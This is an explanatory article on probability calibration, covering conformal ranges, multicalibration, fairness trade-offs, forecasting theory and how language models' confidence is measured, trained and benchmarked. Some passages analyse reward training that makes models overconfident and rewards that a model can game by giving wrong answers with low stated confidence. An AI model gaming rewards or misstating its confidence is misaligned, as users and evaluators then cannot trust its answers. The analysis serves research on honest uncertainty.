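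4. For a new patient, report the prediction plus or minus that score. If the 900th smallest score is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a fall of 12, the range is 6 to 18.

To prove this, we rank the new patient's score, which is still unknown, among the other 999. If the new patient is no different in kind from the others, this score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The range misses the truth only if the score is among the 100 largest, which has a 10% chance. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it holds for any model. A bad model has larger scores and therefore gives wider ranges.

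The same procedure works for a multiple-choice question. The score can be one minus the probability that the model assigned to the right answer. If the 900th smallest score is 0.93, the system reports every option to which the model assigns at least 7%. If the model assigns 70%, 20%, 6% and 4% to four options, the system reports the first two.

The rule needs a minimum amount of data. With eight calibration cases and a 10% target, it uses the ninth smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the range has to be infinite. Nine cases are enough for a finite range, though it may be very wide.

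The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new patients. A hospital has only one calibration set, so the share of its future ranges that contain the truth may be above or below 90%. With 999 cases in the set, that share will usually be between 88% and 92%, but with 99 cases it could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 1,000 cases was equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this assumption. If a hospital calibrates on last year's patients and then starts to admit older ones, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds, although some newer conformal methods adjust the ranges as outcomes come in.

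### When an average hides a group

The 600 answers whose stated probability was corrected from 90% to 80% are calibrated as a group, because 480 of them are right. But if half are in English and half in Swahili, it could be that 285 of the 300 English answers are right (95%) and only 195 of the 300 Swahili ones (65%). The stated 80% would then be 15 points too low for the English answers and 15 points too high for the Swahili ones, and the ECE would still be zero.

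Real models have gaps of this kind. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) finds that LLaMA3, a model aligned mainly on English, is calibrated only in English. The groups can also be much less obvious than languages. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) examines answers about computer security from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Among answers with a predicted 70–80% chance of being right, the average prediction was 76% and 75% were right. But when the model's written reasoning covered several plausible answers, only 50% were right, compared with 91% of the rest.

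If the groups are few and don't overlap, a developer can fit a separate correction for each. Overlapping groups are harder to correct. A single answer may be in Swahili, about medicine and in reply to a long question. Ten such yes-or-no properties divide the answers into as many as 1,024 combinations, most of which will contain hardly any data.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a correction called *multicalibration* in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities are approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Their algorithm looks for a group in which a stated probability doesn't match the observed frequency, such as Swahili answers given a probability of 80%. It changes those predictions to the observed frequency, then searches again because the change may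 have miscalibrated another group. It stops when no group on the list is off by more than a chosen tolerance.

The process has to end because, with exact frequencies, every correction lowers the Brier score. The drop equals the share of answers corrected times the square of the gap. In the example, correcting the 300 Swahili answers lowers the score by 0.3 × 0.15² = 0.00675, and correcting the English ones lowers it by the same amount, so the Brier score of the 1,000 answers falls from 0.196 to 0.1825. This gain is in resolution, which ordinary recalibration can't improve. These corrections can improve it because they use new information, the language of the answer. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove more generally that multicalibration barely reduces accuracy.

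Multicalibration needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that ordinary calibration to within an error of ε takes about 1/ε² examples, while multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ if the list of groups can grow as ε shrinks. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data for ordinary calibration and eight times as much for multicalibration. For an error of 0.05, ignoring constants, they need about 400 and 8,000 examples. Ordinary calibration needs so few because a predictor can achieve it by stating the base rate every time. For a short, fixed list of groups, multicalibration also takes about 1/ε² examples, but the constant can double with each group added.

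Estimating the multicalibration error of an existing predictor can take more computation than learning a multicalibrated predictor from scratch, according to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026).

The practical benefit depends on whether the groups reveal errors that the predictor still makes. Fedorova and colleagues had a language model label the reasoning behind each answer, for example by whether it revised an earlier claim. Adding these groups to a list of topics lowered the Brier score on new answers by 4.5% to 15% on four benchmarks. The gains may be small on tabular data, judging by earlier work cited in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025).

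### Guarantees for individuals and unnamed groups

The guarantee for conformal ranges is an average over all cases, so the ranges can still fail for a whole subgroup. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for older patients. Ideally, the 95% guarantee would hold for each patient, given their age, symptoms and history.

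If the patients' data vary continuously, such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about how outcomes relate to the data. No two patients are exactly alike, so the calibration set contains nobody with exactly the new patient's characteristics. Outcomes for patients with those characteristics could differ from outcomes for similar patients, and the calibration set can't rule this out. To keep the guarantee however outcomes relate to the data, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average.

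Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker requirement: 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, whether or not anyone has named the group in advance. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone a 99.5% range instead of a 95% one. The ranges then miss only 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, that group has a miss rate of 5%. But the ranges become about 43% wider if the model's errors follow a bell curve, and the increase can be much greater if large errors are more common than a bell curve implies.

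Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this crude one. Protecting every possible group is as demanding as protecting against all the misses falling in one group.

Guarantees are still possible for groups chosen beforehand. A hospital can divide its patients by age and sex and run split conformal prediction separately in each group. Each group needs its own calibration cases, so splitting 999 patients into ten equal groups leaves about 100 in each. Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, which works well if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data.

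### Equal calibration and equal errors

Calibration within every group does not guarantee fairness between groups, as a 2016 dispute over COMPAS showed. American courts used this tool to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Critics found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Other analysts replied that the tool's scores were equally well calibrated for both groups.

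*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that risk scores can meet three conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who turn out positive have the same average score in each group, and that the same holds for people who turn out negative.

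Suppose a model predicts that each patient at two clinics has either an 80% or a 20% chance of having a disease, and is perfectly calibrated at both clinics.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 80% | 50, of whom 40 are ill | 20, of whom 16 are ill |
| Patients at 20% | 50, of whom 10 are ill | 80, of whom 16 are ill |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Average score of the ill | 68% | 50% |
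| Average score of the healthy | 32% | 24% |
| Ill patients scored at 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Healthy patients scored at 80% | 20% | 6% |

If doctors treat only the patients given an 80% probability of being ill, they miss half of the ill patients at clinic B and a fifth of those at clinic A, but they treat more healthy people at clinic A.

The reason is a matter of counting. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who are ill. Let p be the base rate, x the average score of the healthy and y the average score of the ill. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

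$$\frac{x}{1-y}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side is the same too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 0 and y = 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version: if the conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues favour calibration over equalizing errors across groups. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the wetter city could complain that the forecaster gave her city's sunny days a much higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days. But nobody could have known beforehand which days would be sunny, so they argue that the forecaster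 did nothing wrong. They accept that the argument is weaker if the base rates result from past injustice, for example if it lowered some people's salaries and so made them less likely to repay a loan. In that case someone may want to equalize the errors.

The conflict also affects how people review a language model's answers. Once multicalibration has moved the probabilities to 95% for English answers and 65% for Swahili ones, a company that sends every answer below 80% to a human will catch all 105 Swahili mistakes and none of the 15 English ones.

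### Calibration without knowledge

All these results concern probabilities that fit the outcomes. In 1982 the statistician Philip Dawid described calibration as this kind of fit over the long run, and a weather forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather.

Suppose first that the forecaster follows a fixed method, and that an opponent who knows the method controls the weather. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecaster can't be calibrated.

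In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a suitable method of choosing forecasts partly at random becomes calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, with probability as close to one as desired. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must settle today's weather without knowing today's random choice. If the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40% and 50%, for example, the opponent cannot make rain follow only the lower number.

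In their review *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. The forecaster loses an amount equal to the calibration error, and the opponent wins it. If the opponent had to announce a strategy first, including the probabilities behind any random choices, the forecaster could work out the true chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest permitted value and end up nearly calibrated. By the minimax theorem, a player in a game like this who can limit the loss by moving second can limit it equally well by moving first, with the right random strategy. The forecaster therefore has a strategy that works without any announcement, and so without any knowledge of the weather.

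Forecasts approach calibration slowly. As *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) recounts, Foster and Vohra's original bound on the total error over T days grows as T^(2/3). The bound on the average daily error therefore shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many days. Researchers have since shown that the 2/3 exponent can be somewhat lower.

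A forecaster can pass stricter tests of calibration without knowing the true probabilities. If the weather repeats in a pattern of two dry days and two wet ones, a constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. That forecast fails on days that follow two dry ones, which are always wet. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that a random method can pass any countable list of such checks, even an infinite one. Sandroni also showed that if a test reaches a verdict in finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster who knows the test can pass it just as reliably.

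Poor calibration is therefore stronger evidence against a forecaster than good calibration is in a forecaster's favor. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave a 65% chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. That record shows that the pundits' probabilities were wrong. A good record might come from knowledge, but it might also come from stating the base rate or using a method that adjusts to past outcomes.

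Comparing forecasters is more informative. A proper score can show that one forecaster did better than another on the same days, but it can't show that either knew the true probabilities, because nobody knows the best possible score. Foster and Vohra describe tests that can identify which of two forecasters knows the probabilities, provided one of them does. Limits on computation also help. Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which no known method does efficiently on ordinary computers.

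The random method also needs feedback, since each forecast depends on earlier outcomes. A system that updates its probabilities every day as results arrive could use the method, so a long calibrated record from such a system is weak evidence of what it knows. A model that answers a fixed set of questions without learning the results could not use it, though the model could still state the base rate if its developers had supplied that figure.

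## Confidence in language models

Testers have to choose which number to treat as a language model's confidence, because the model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than announcing a probability as a weather forecaster does. They can use the probabilities of the tokens, ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, or train a classifier on the network's internal activity. These numbers can differ widely for the same answer. The training that makes a model good at solving problems also tends to make it overconfident.

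### Token probabilities

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{question and earlier tokens})$$

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give long answers low scores. Ten tokens at 90% each give 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Testers therefore often use the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product for an answer of n tokens. In this example, it is 90%.

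Confidence based on the probabilities a model assigns to its text takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. However, the user needs access to these probabilities, which not every company provides. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that this measure reflects how likely the text is, not how likely the answer is to be right. If a model answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half, "Paris" gets only 50%, even though the model never names another city.

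It is also hard to measure confidence in models that reason at length before answering. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) explains that most of the words in the reasoning have little to do with whether the answer is right, so testers may count only the tokens of the final answer. But the answer has often already appeared in the reasoning, and the model copies it with near certainty whether or not it is right.

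### Stated percentages

Users can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage in any chat window, which uses a few extra tokens. This can work well. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put 100 trivia questions to models from two families and found that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Those figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors.

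The confidence a language model reports depends on how someone asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the request without changing its meaning, the reported confidence in the same answers changed by four to eight percentage points on average. A company that accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would have changed its decision on 4% to 9% of the answers.

Models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, even after training that rewards good calibration. For models trained this way, Fan and colleagues calculated how many equally common values would give the same spread as the stated confidences, and found fewer than ten. Right and wrong answers therefore often get the same percentage, and no later correction can separate them.

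### Agreement among samples

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Zollo and colleagues define the *self-consistency* of an answer as the probability that another, independent response would agree with it. If a model names Paris in six responses out of ten, the estimated self-consistency of that answer is about 60%. Generating ten responses takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

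Someone has to decide which answers agree. *Semantic entropy*, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and a second model usually makes that judgement. The measure is then

$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \ln p_g$$

where p_g is the share of responses in group g. If six of ten responses mean Paris, three mean Geneva and one means Vienna, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten used different words and a program compared only the wording, the entropy would be 2.30, the highest possible value for ten responses. Semantic entropy describes the question, so "Paris" and "Vienna" get the same value here, although their self-consistency differs. The original method also uses token probabilities, and Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, therefore class it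 as needing access to the model's internals. Counting responses, as here, needs only the text.

Agreement between a model's responses is low when a question has many good answers. For example, a model asked for a prime number can name a different one each time and always be right. Consistent mistakes are a more serious problem, because agreement is then high even though the answer is wrong. In the trivia test, Meyer and colleagues drew three more responses to each question. All three repeated the mistake for four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Agreement had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790, well below those of stated confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg had found agreement more informative than stated confidence, but they used small models and ten samples.

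Zollo and colleagues reduced the sampling needed to estimate self-consistency. They draw two responses to each of several hundred questions and record whether the two agree. One pair is too few to measure self-consistency on a single question, but the share of matching pairs among questions with similar token probabilities estimates their average self-consistency. Isotonic regression can then convert token probabilities into expected agreement. Once the rule is fitted, the model needs only one response per question, and nobody has to supply correct answers. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only agreement, so the confidence will be too high if the model agrees with itself more often than it is right.

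### Probes

A network's activations are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts whether the network's answer is right. The simplest kind has the same formula as Platt scaling, but with thousands of inputs instead of one score.

Training a probe requires access to a model's internals and many answers already marked right or wrong. Once trained, the probe takes little compute to run, but it may fail on questions it wasn't trained on.

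*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies directions in a model's activations that correlate with high or low stated confidence. Pushing the activations along one of these directions changes the percentage the model gives. A stated percentage can therefore reflect measurable activity inside the network, though that activity may be a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

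### The same answer with a different confidence

Researchers disagree about which kind of confidence is best. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, cite one study that favours stated percentages, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement over stated percentages. They suspected that part of the disagreement came from how researchers measure confidence.

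To test this, they combined five open models with four sets of questions, which gave 20 settings. In each, they recorded the model's answers, its stated confidence and whether the answers were right, and kept all three fixed. They changed only the text that came before the answer when they computed its token probability. This text was the bare question in one version and, in another, the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

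The average token confidence was 15% after the bare question and 73% after the original prompt. It was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings with the bare question and above it in all 20 with the original prompt. The average ECE was almost the same (0.309 and 0.308) because overconfidence had replaced underconfidence. The AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers by confidence had changed too. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so a researcher looking at identical answers could conclude that it separates correct from incorrect answers better than token confidence does (using the bare question) or worse (using the original prompt).

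The wording of the instruction mattered most. Asking for a short answer, without mentioning confidence, was enough to remove the AUROC advantage of stated percentages.

Kim and Kang also gave the models ready-made answers and asked only for the percentage. Models gave the trivia set's main spelling of a correct answer 11 points more than another accepted spelling. A correct answer got only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one, and in 22% of the pairs it got less. When a model had answered a question wrongly, it gave its own mistake about as much confidence as the correct answer. These results suggest that a model's percentages are a poor way to check answers from elsewhere.

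The main experiment covers short English answers from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), but the effect also appeared in models with up to 72 billion. Kim and Kang advise developers to measure token confidence and choose any cut-off with the prompt that the finished system will use, because a correction fitted under one prompt does not carry over to another.

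### What training on correct answers does

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text, with the log score as the penalty. Because the log score is strictly proper, pretraining rewards honest token probabilities. Later stages reward other things. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), for example, the model writes several responses to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the correct responses more likely.

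Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B in this way and tracked its confidence on problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The standard deviation fell from about eight percentage points to three, which leaves little room for wrong answers to have lower confidence than right ones. Overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model had become better at mathematics.

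Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the question shows which. A model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% has calibrated token probabilities, and its average reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always writes A averages 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Repeated sampling doesn't reveal the uncertainty, since every sample will be A.

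Ma and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They conclude that the best strategy always puts all its probability on a single response. This is slightly too strong, because several correct responses could share the probability. But they are right that the reward gives no reason to keep any probability on a second-best answer. It also gives no reason to state an honest percentage, since the checking program ignores it.

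### Rewarding honest percentages

The obvious remedy is to include the percentage in the reward. This idea dates back to at least 2022. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment from that year in which researchers trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state a probability with each answer. They penalized the squared error, which amounts to using the Brier score.

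Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines this penalty with the reward for correctness. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the formula as

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward works out as

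$$p - \left[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Under RLCR, the model's average reward is highest, at p², when its stated confidence q equals p, the probability that its answer is right. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, RLVR gives an average reward of 0.3 whatever confidence the model states. RLCR gives an average of 0.09 if the model states 30% and −0.40 if it states 100%. Because p² grows with p, the model still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be right.

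That last property doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. If the log score replaces the Brier score, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.31. It could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns zero. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) note in *CALIBER* that a reward for calibration alone has a similar flaw, because a model can earn it by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

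In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared these rewards by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics and testing it on mathematics and six other benchmarks of reasoning and factual knowledge. Their own method, RL-ARC, has the model give a second percentage for the soundness of its reasoning. It penalizes a high value when the answer is wrong, and a gap between the two percentages when the answer is right.

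| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| RLVR | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

RLVR made calibration worse outside mathematics, and the calibration rewards reversed most of that with little loss of accuracy. But a model can lower its ECE simply by learning to state lower percentages. On the other benchmarks, a model that stated 51% for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.25. RLCR did no better, at 0.26, and RL-ARC did slightly better, at 0.23. The problem is clearer in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B. Outside mathematics, its ECE was 0.50 with RLVR and 0.16 with RL-ARC, but its AUROC with RL-ARC was only 0.54, close to chance.

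The calibration term can also slow down learning. The formula shows that calibration and accuracy don't conflict at the optimum, but Ma and colleagues prove that they do conflict during training if the model is overconfident and its more confident responses are more often right. Making confident responses rarer then improves calibration but lowers accuracy. They therefore score the two parts of the response separately, so that correctness affects only the reasoning and calibration affects only the confidence percentage. This reduced the average ECE of Qwen3-8B on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128, with about the same accuracy as RLVR.

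Finlay and colleagues argue that a single confidence percentage has to cover two different estimates. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only how often it solves problems like this one. Afterwards, it can estimate how likely its particular solution is to be correct. They therefore train the model to give a percentage at each stage. If it solves a problem in six of eight attempts, they train the first percentage towards 75% on every attempt, and the second towards 100% on the six successes and 0% on the two failures. On a mathematics benchmark, this more than halved the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 7-billion-parameter model compared with the best single-percentage method. The method also had the lowest ECE and Brier score on two benchmarks unlike the training data, GPQA (hard science questions) and TriviaQA.

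Puri and colleagues train a model to list several answers, each with its own percentage. In one example, the model gives a patient who has a fever and is coughing up blood a 40% chance of tuberculosis, 30% of pneumonia and 30% of bronchitis. On a set of diagnostic cases, the lists of three contained an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained with RLCR. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right less often than the RLCR model's answer (43% against 55%).

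Fan and colleagues observed only a few distinct percentages, which may partly result from the way models produce them. A model that writes 70% half the time and 90% the other half has an average Brier penalty 0.01 higher than one that always writes 80%, so training favours a fixed reply. Fan and colleagues therefore reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and use the relative probability of the high-confidence token as the confidence. This number can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly.

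### What trained confidence tracks

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might be learning to recognize its mistakes, to identify the topics it is good at, or simply to detect how strongly it favours one answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to distinguish these possibilities. They trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, their probability of choosing the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of training.

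The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards. Some of that gain may come from the change of method, since Yax and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a number before training and used a probe afterwards.

They then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which is high when a model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong. If a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is about 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

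On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. The arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while the training set had nothing similar to a medical topic such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence went back to following consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence followed consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

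Their explanation is that a model may have learned a false statement as firmly as a true one, so that nothing inside it distinguishes the two. On questions similar to its training data, the model can rely on how often it has been right about such questions, much as an outsider could learn which topics it does badly on. The experiment used small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that works through a problem may notice errors that these could not. For factual recall, though, the experiment suggests that good calibration on familiar questions is weak evidence that a model will avoid confident mistakes on new ones.

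### When guessing pays

Many benchmarks don't require models to state their confidence and count only correct answers. A blank then scores the same as a mistake, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Yax and colleagues cite this scoring as one reason models invent facts.

A penalty for wrong answers changes that. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. A model with probability p of being right expects

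$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. Answering therefore pays only if p is greater than t. To discourage answers below 50% confidence, a mistake has to cost one point. For 75% it has to cost three points, and for 90% nine. Scoring by accuracy alone sets t to zero, so any chance of being right is worth taking.

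The penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose one model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the rest. Another answers the same 70 correctly but guesses at the other 30 and gets three right. The second has the higher accuracy, 73% against 70%. If the benchmark deducts a point for each mistake, the second model scores 46 and the first scores 70.

The right confidence threshold t depends on the use. A wrong suggestion in a brainstorming session does almost no harm, while a wrong drug dose may kill someone. Users can choose their own threshold if a model gives well-calibrated percentages, but not if it only answers or abstains, because the threshold is then built into the model.

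### Why a pretrained model invents rare facts

Pretraining produces some false statements even without any reward for guessing. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody could work out from the rest of the data. They show that a calibrated model states false facts of this kind at a rate close to the share of such facts that occur exactly once in its training data, provided no single fact is too probable. This holds even if the data contain no errors.

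The argument starts from an estimate that I. J. Good and Alan Turing devised. Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, of which 200 occur only once. Any one of the 1,000 is absent from the other 999 only if it occurs once, as 200 do, so about 20% of further statements from the same source would be new.

A model is calibrated in this sense if it produces each kind of statement about as often as that kind occurs in real text. About 20% of a calibrated model's birthday statements must therefore be about birthdays absent from its training data. The model cannot determine which of 365 dates is right for a given person, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

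Kalai and Vempala's theorem does not apply to models that learn to abstain, because it assumes that a model is calibrated in the sense of imitating its training data. Later training can break this assumption by teaching the model to write "I don't know" where the original text would have given a date. The model's stated percentages can still match its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala also point out that the theorem does not explain why models get arithmetic wrong or invent the kinds of facts that tend to appear many times in training data, such as the titles of books and articles. Better designs or training methods might prevent those errors.

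### Late-2026 models

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current test from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, scores abstention directly. It uses factual questions about fields such as law, health, business and software, and the company publishes three figures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which corresponds to t = 50% in the terms above. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not get right, including those where it abstained or answered in part.

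Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which leaves about 9% that it answers partly or not at all. So when it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer somewhat more than half the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second on accuracy when it was released, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

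Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. This rate should be read alongside the other figures, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third with 8%, and another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, was first with 1% on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard.

Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models had net scores only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The rise to 67 came on a harder test, because the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy.

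Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions by subject experts, measures calibration by asking models to give their confidence as a percentage. At its launch in January 2025, the leading models got fewer than one question in ten right, and their calibration errors were above 70 percentage points. The models were plainly overconfident, but the test exaggerated this because its makers had kept only questions that leading models failed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 1,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong. On a test made up of only those 100 questions, it would be 90% confident and get every answer wrong. The exam's answer key also contained errors, so some answers marked wrong were right.

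## Where reference answers come from and how often they are wrong

Other benchmarks besides Humanity's Last Exam have errors in their answer keys. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, the general-knowledge test, contain errors, including 57% of those in virology. Such errors made little difference when models failed half of a test. On many benchmarks, the best models now answer nearly every question correctly, so wrong keys can account for most of the remaining failures.

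### Kinds of reference

Observed outcomes, such as whether it rained, need the least judgement. But the record may be of something slightly different from what the tester wants to know. The data behind COMPAS, for example, showed who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Physical measurements come with a stated uncertainty if the laboratory has done its work properly. Their typical errors include a technician swapping two blood samples or an instrument drifting between calibrations.

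When no outcome or measurement exists, testers rely on people's judgement. In expert adjudication, several specialists judge each case separately and a rule settles their disagreements. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) used this method to recheck a benchmark for identifying which dictionary sense a word has in a given sentence. Three lexicographers reviewed the items that looked suspicious, and agreement between any two settled an item. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer. Experts are expensive, so such reviews usually cover only part of a benchmark.

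Crowd workers are cheaper, and they labelled the image benchmark ImageNet. Annotators later rechecked its 50,000 validation images and drew a box around every noticeable object. According to them, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong, as Guo reports in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026). Another relabelling project put the figure at 15.7%, and the two projects agree on whether a label is right for only 86% of the images. Crowds do better with simpler categories. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes compared with ImageNet's thousand, only 0.8% of the test labels differ from the most common answer of about 50 people.

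Many answer keys come from existing exams, and copying them introduces new errors. Students collected MMLU's questions from free websites, and in some cases MMLU lists a different answer from the source, such as C instead of B. Later benchmarks also reuse earlier ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found wrong answers from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in newer benchmarks whose makers had assumed they were correct.

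For long answers, testers often write a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. A rubric can leave out a sound alternative, or reward something easy to check in place of what matters. Labels from mechanical rules and older judge models have the same weakness. Land and Bikel give an example about business etiquette in Japan, in which the preferred answer states that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. (Software tests, the usual reference for code, can also reject programs that work.)

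### Cohen's kappa

Testers can rarely compare human judgements with the truth, so they usually check whether the judges agree with each other. Suppose two cardiologists read the same 100 heart recordings. They agree that 4 show atrial fibrillation and 90 show a normal rhythm. Each also finds fibrillation in 3 recordings that the other calls normal. They agree on 94% of the recordings, but each calls 93% of them normal, so they would often agree even if they assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Both would say "normal" for 0.93 × 0.93 = 86.5% of recordings and "fibrillation" for 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.5%, which makes 87% agreement by chance.

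Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

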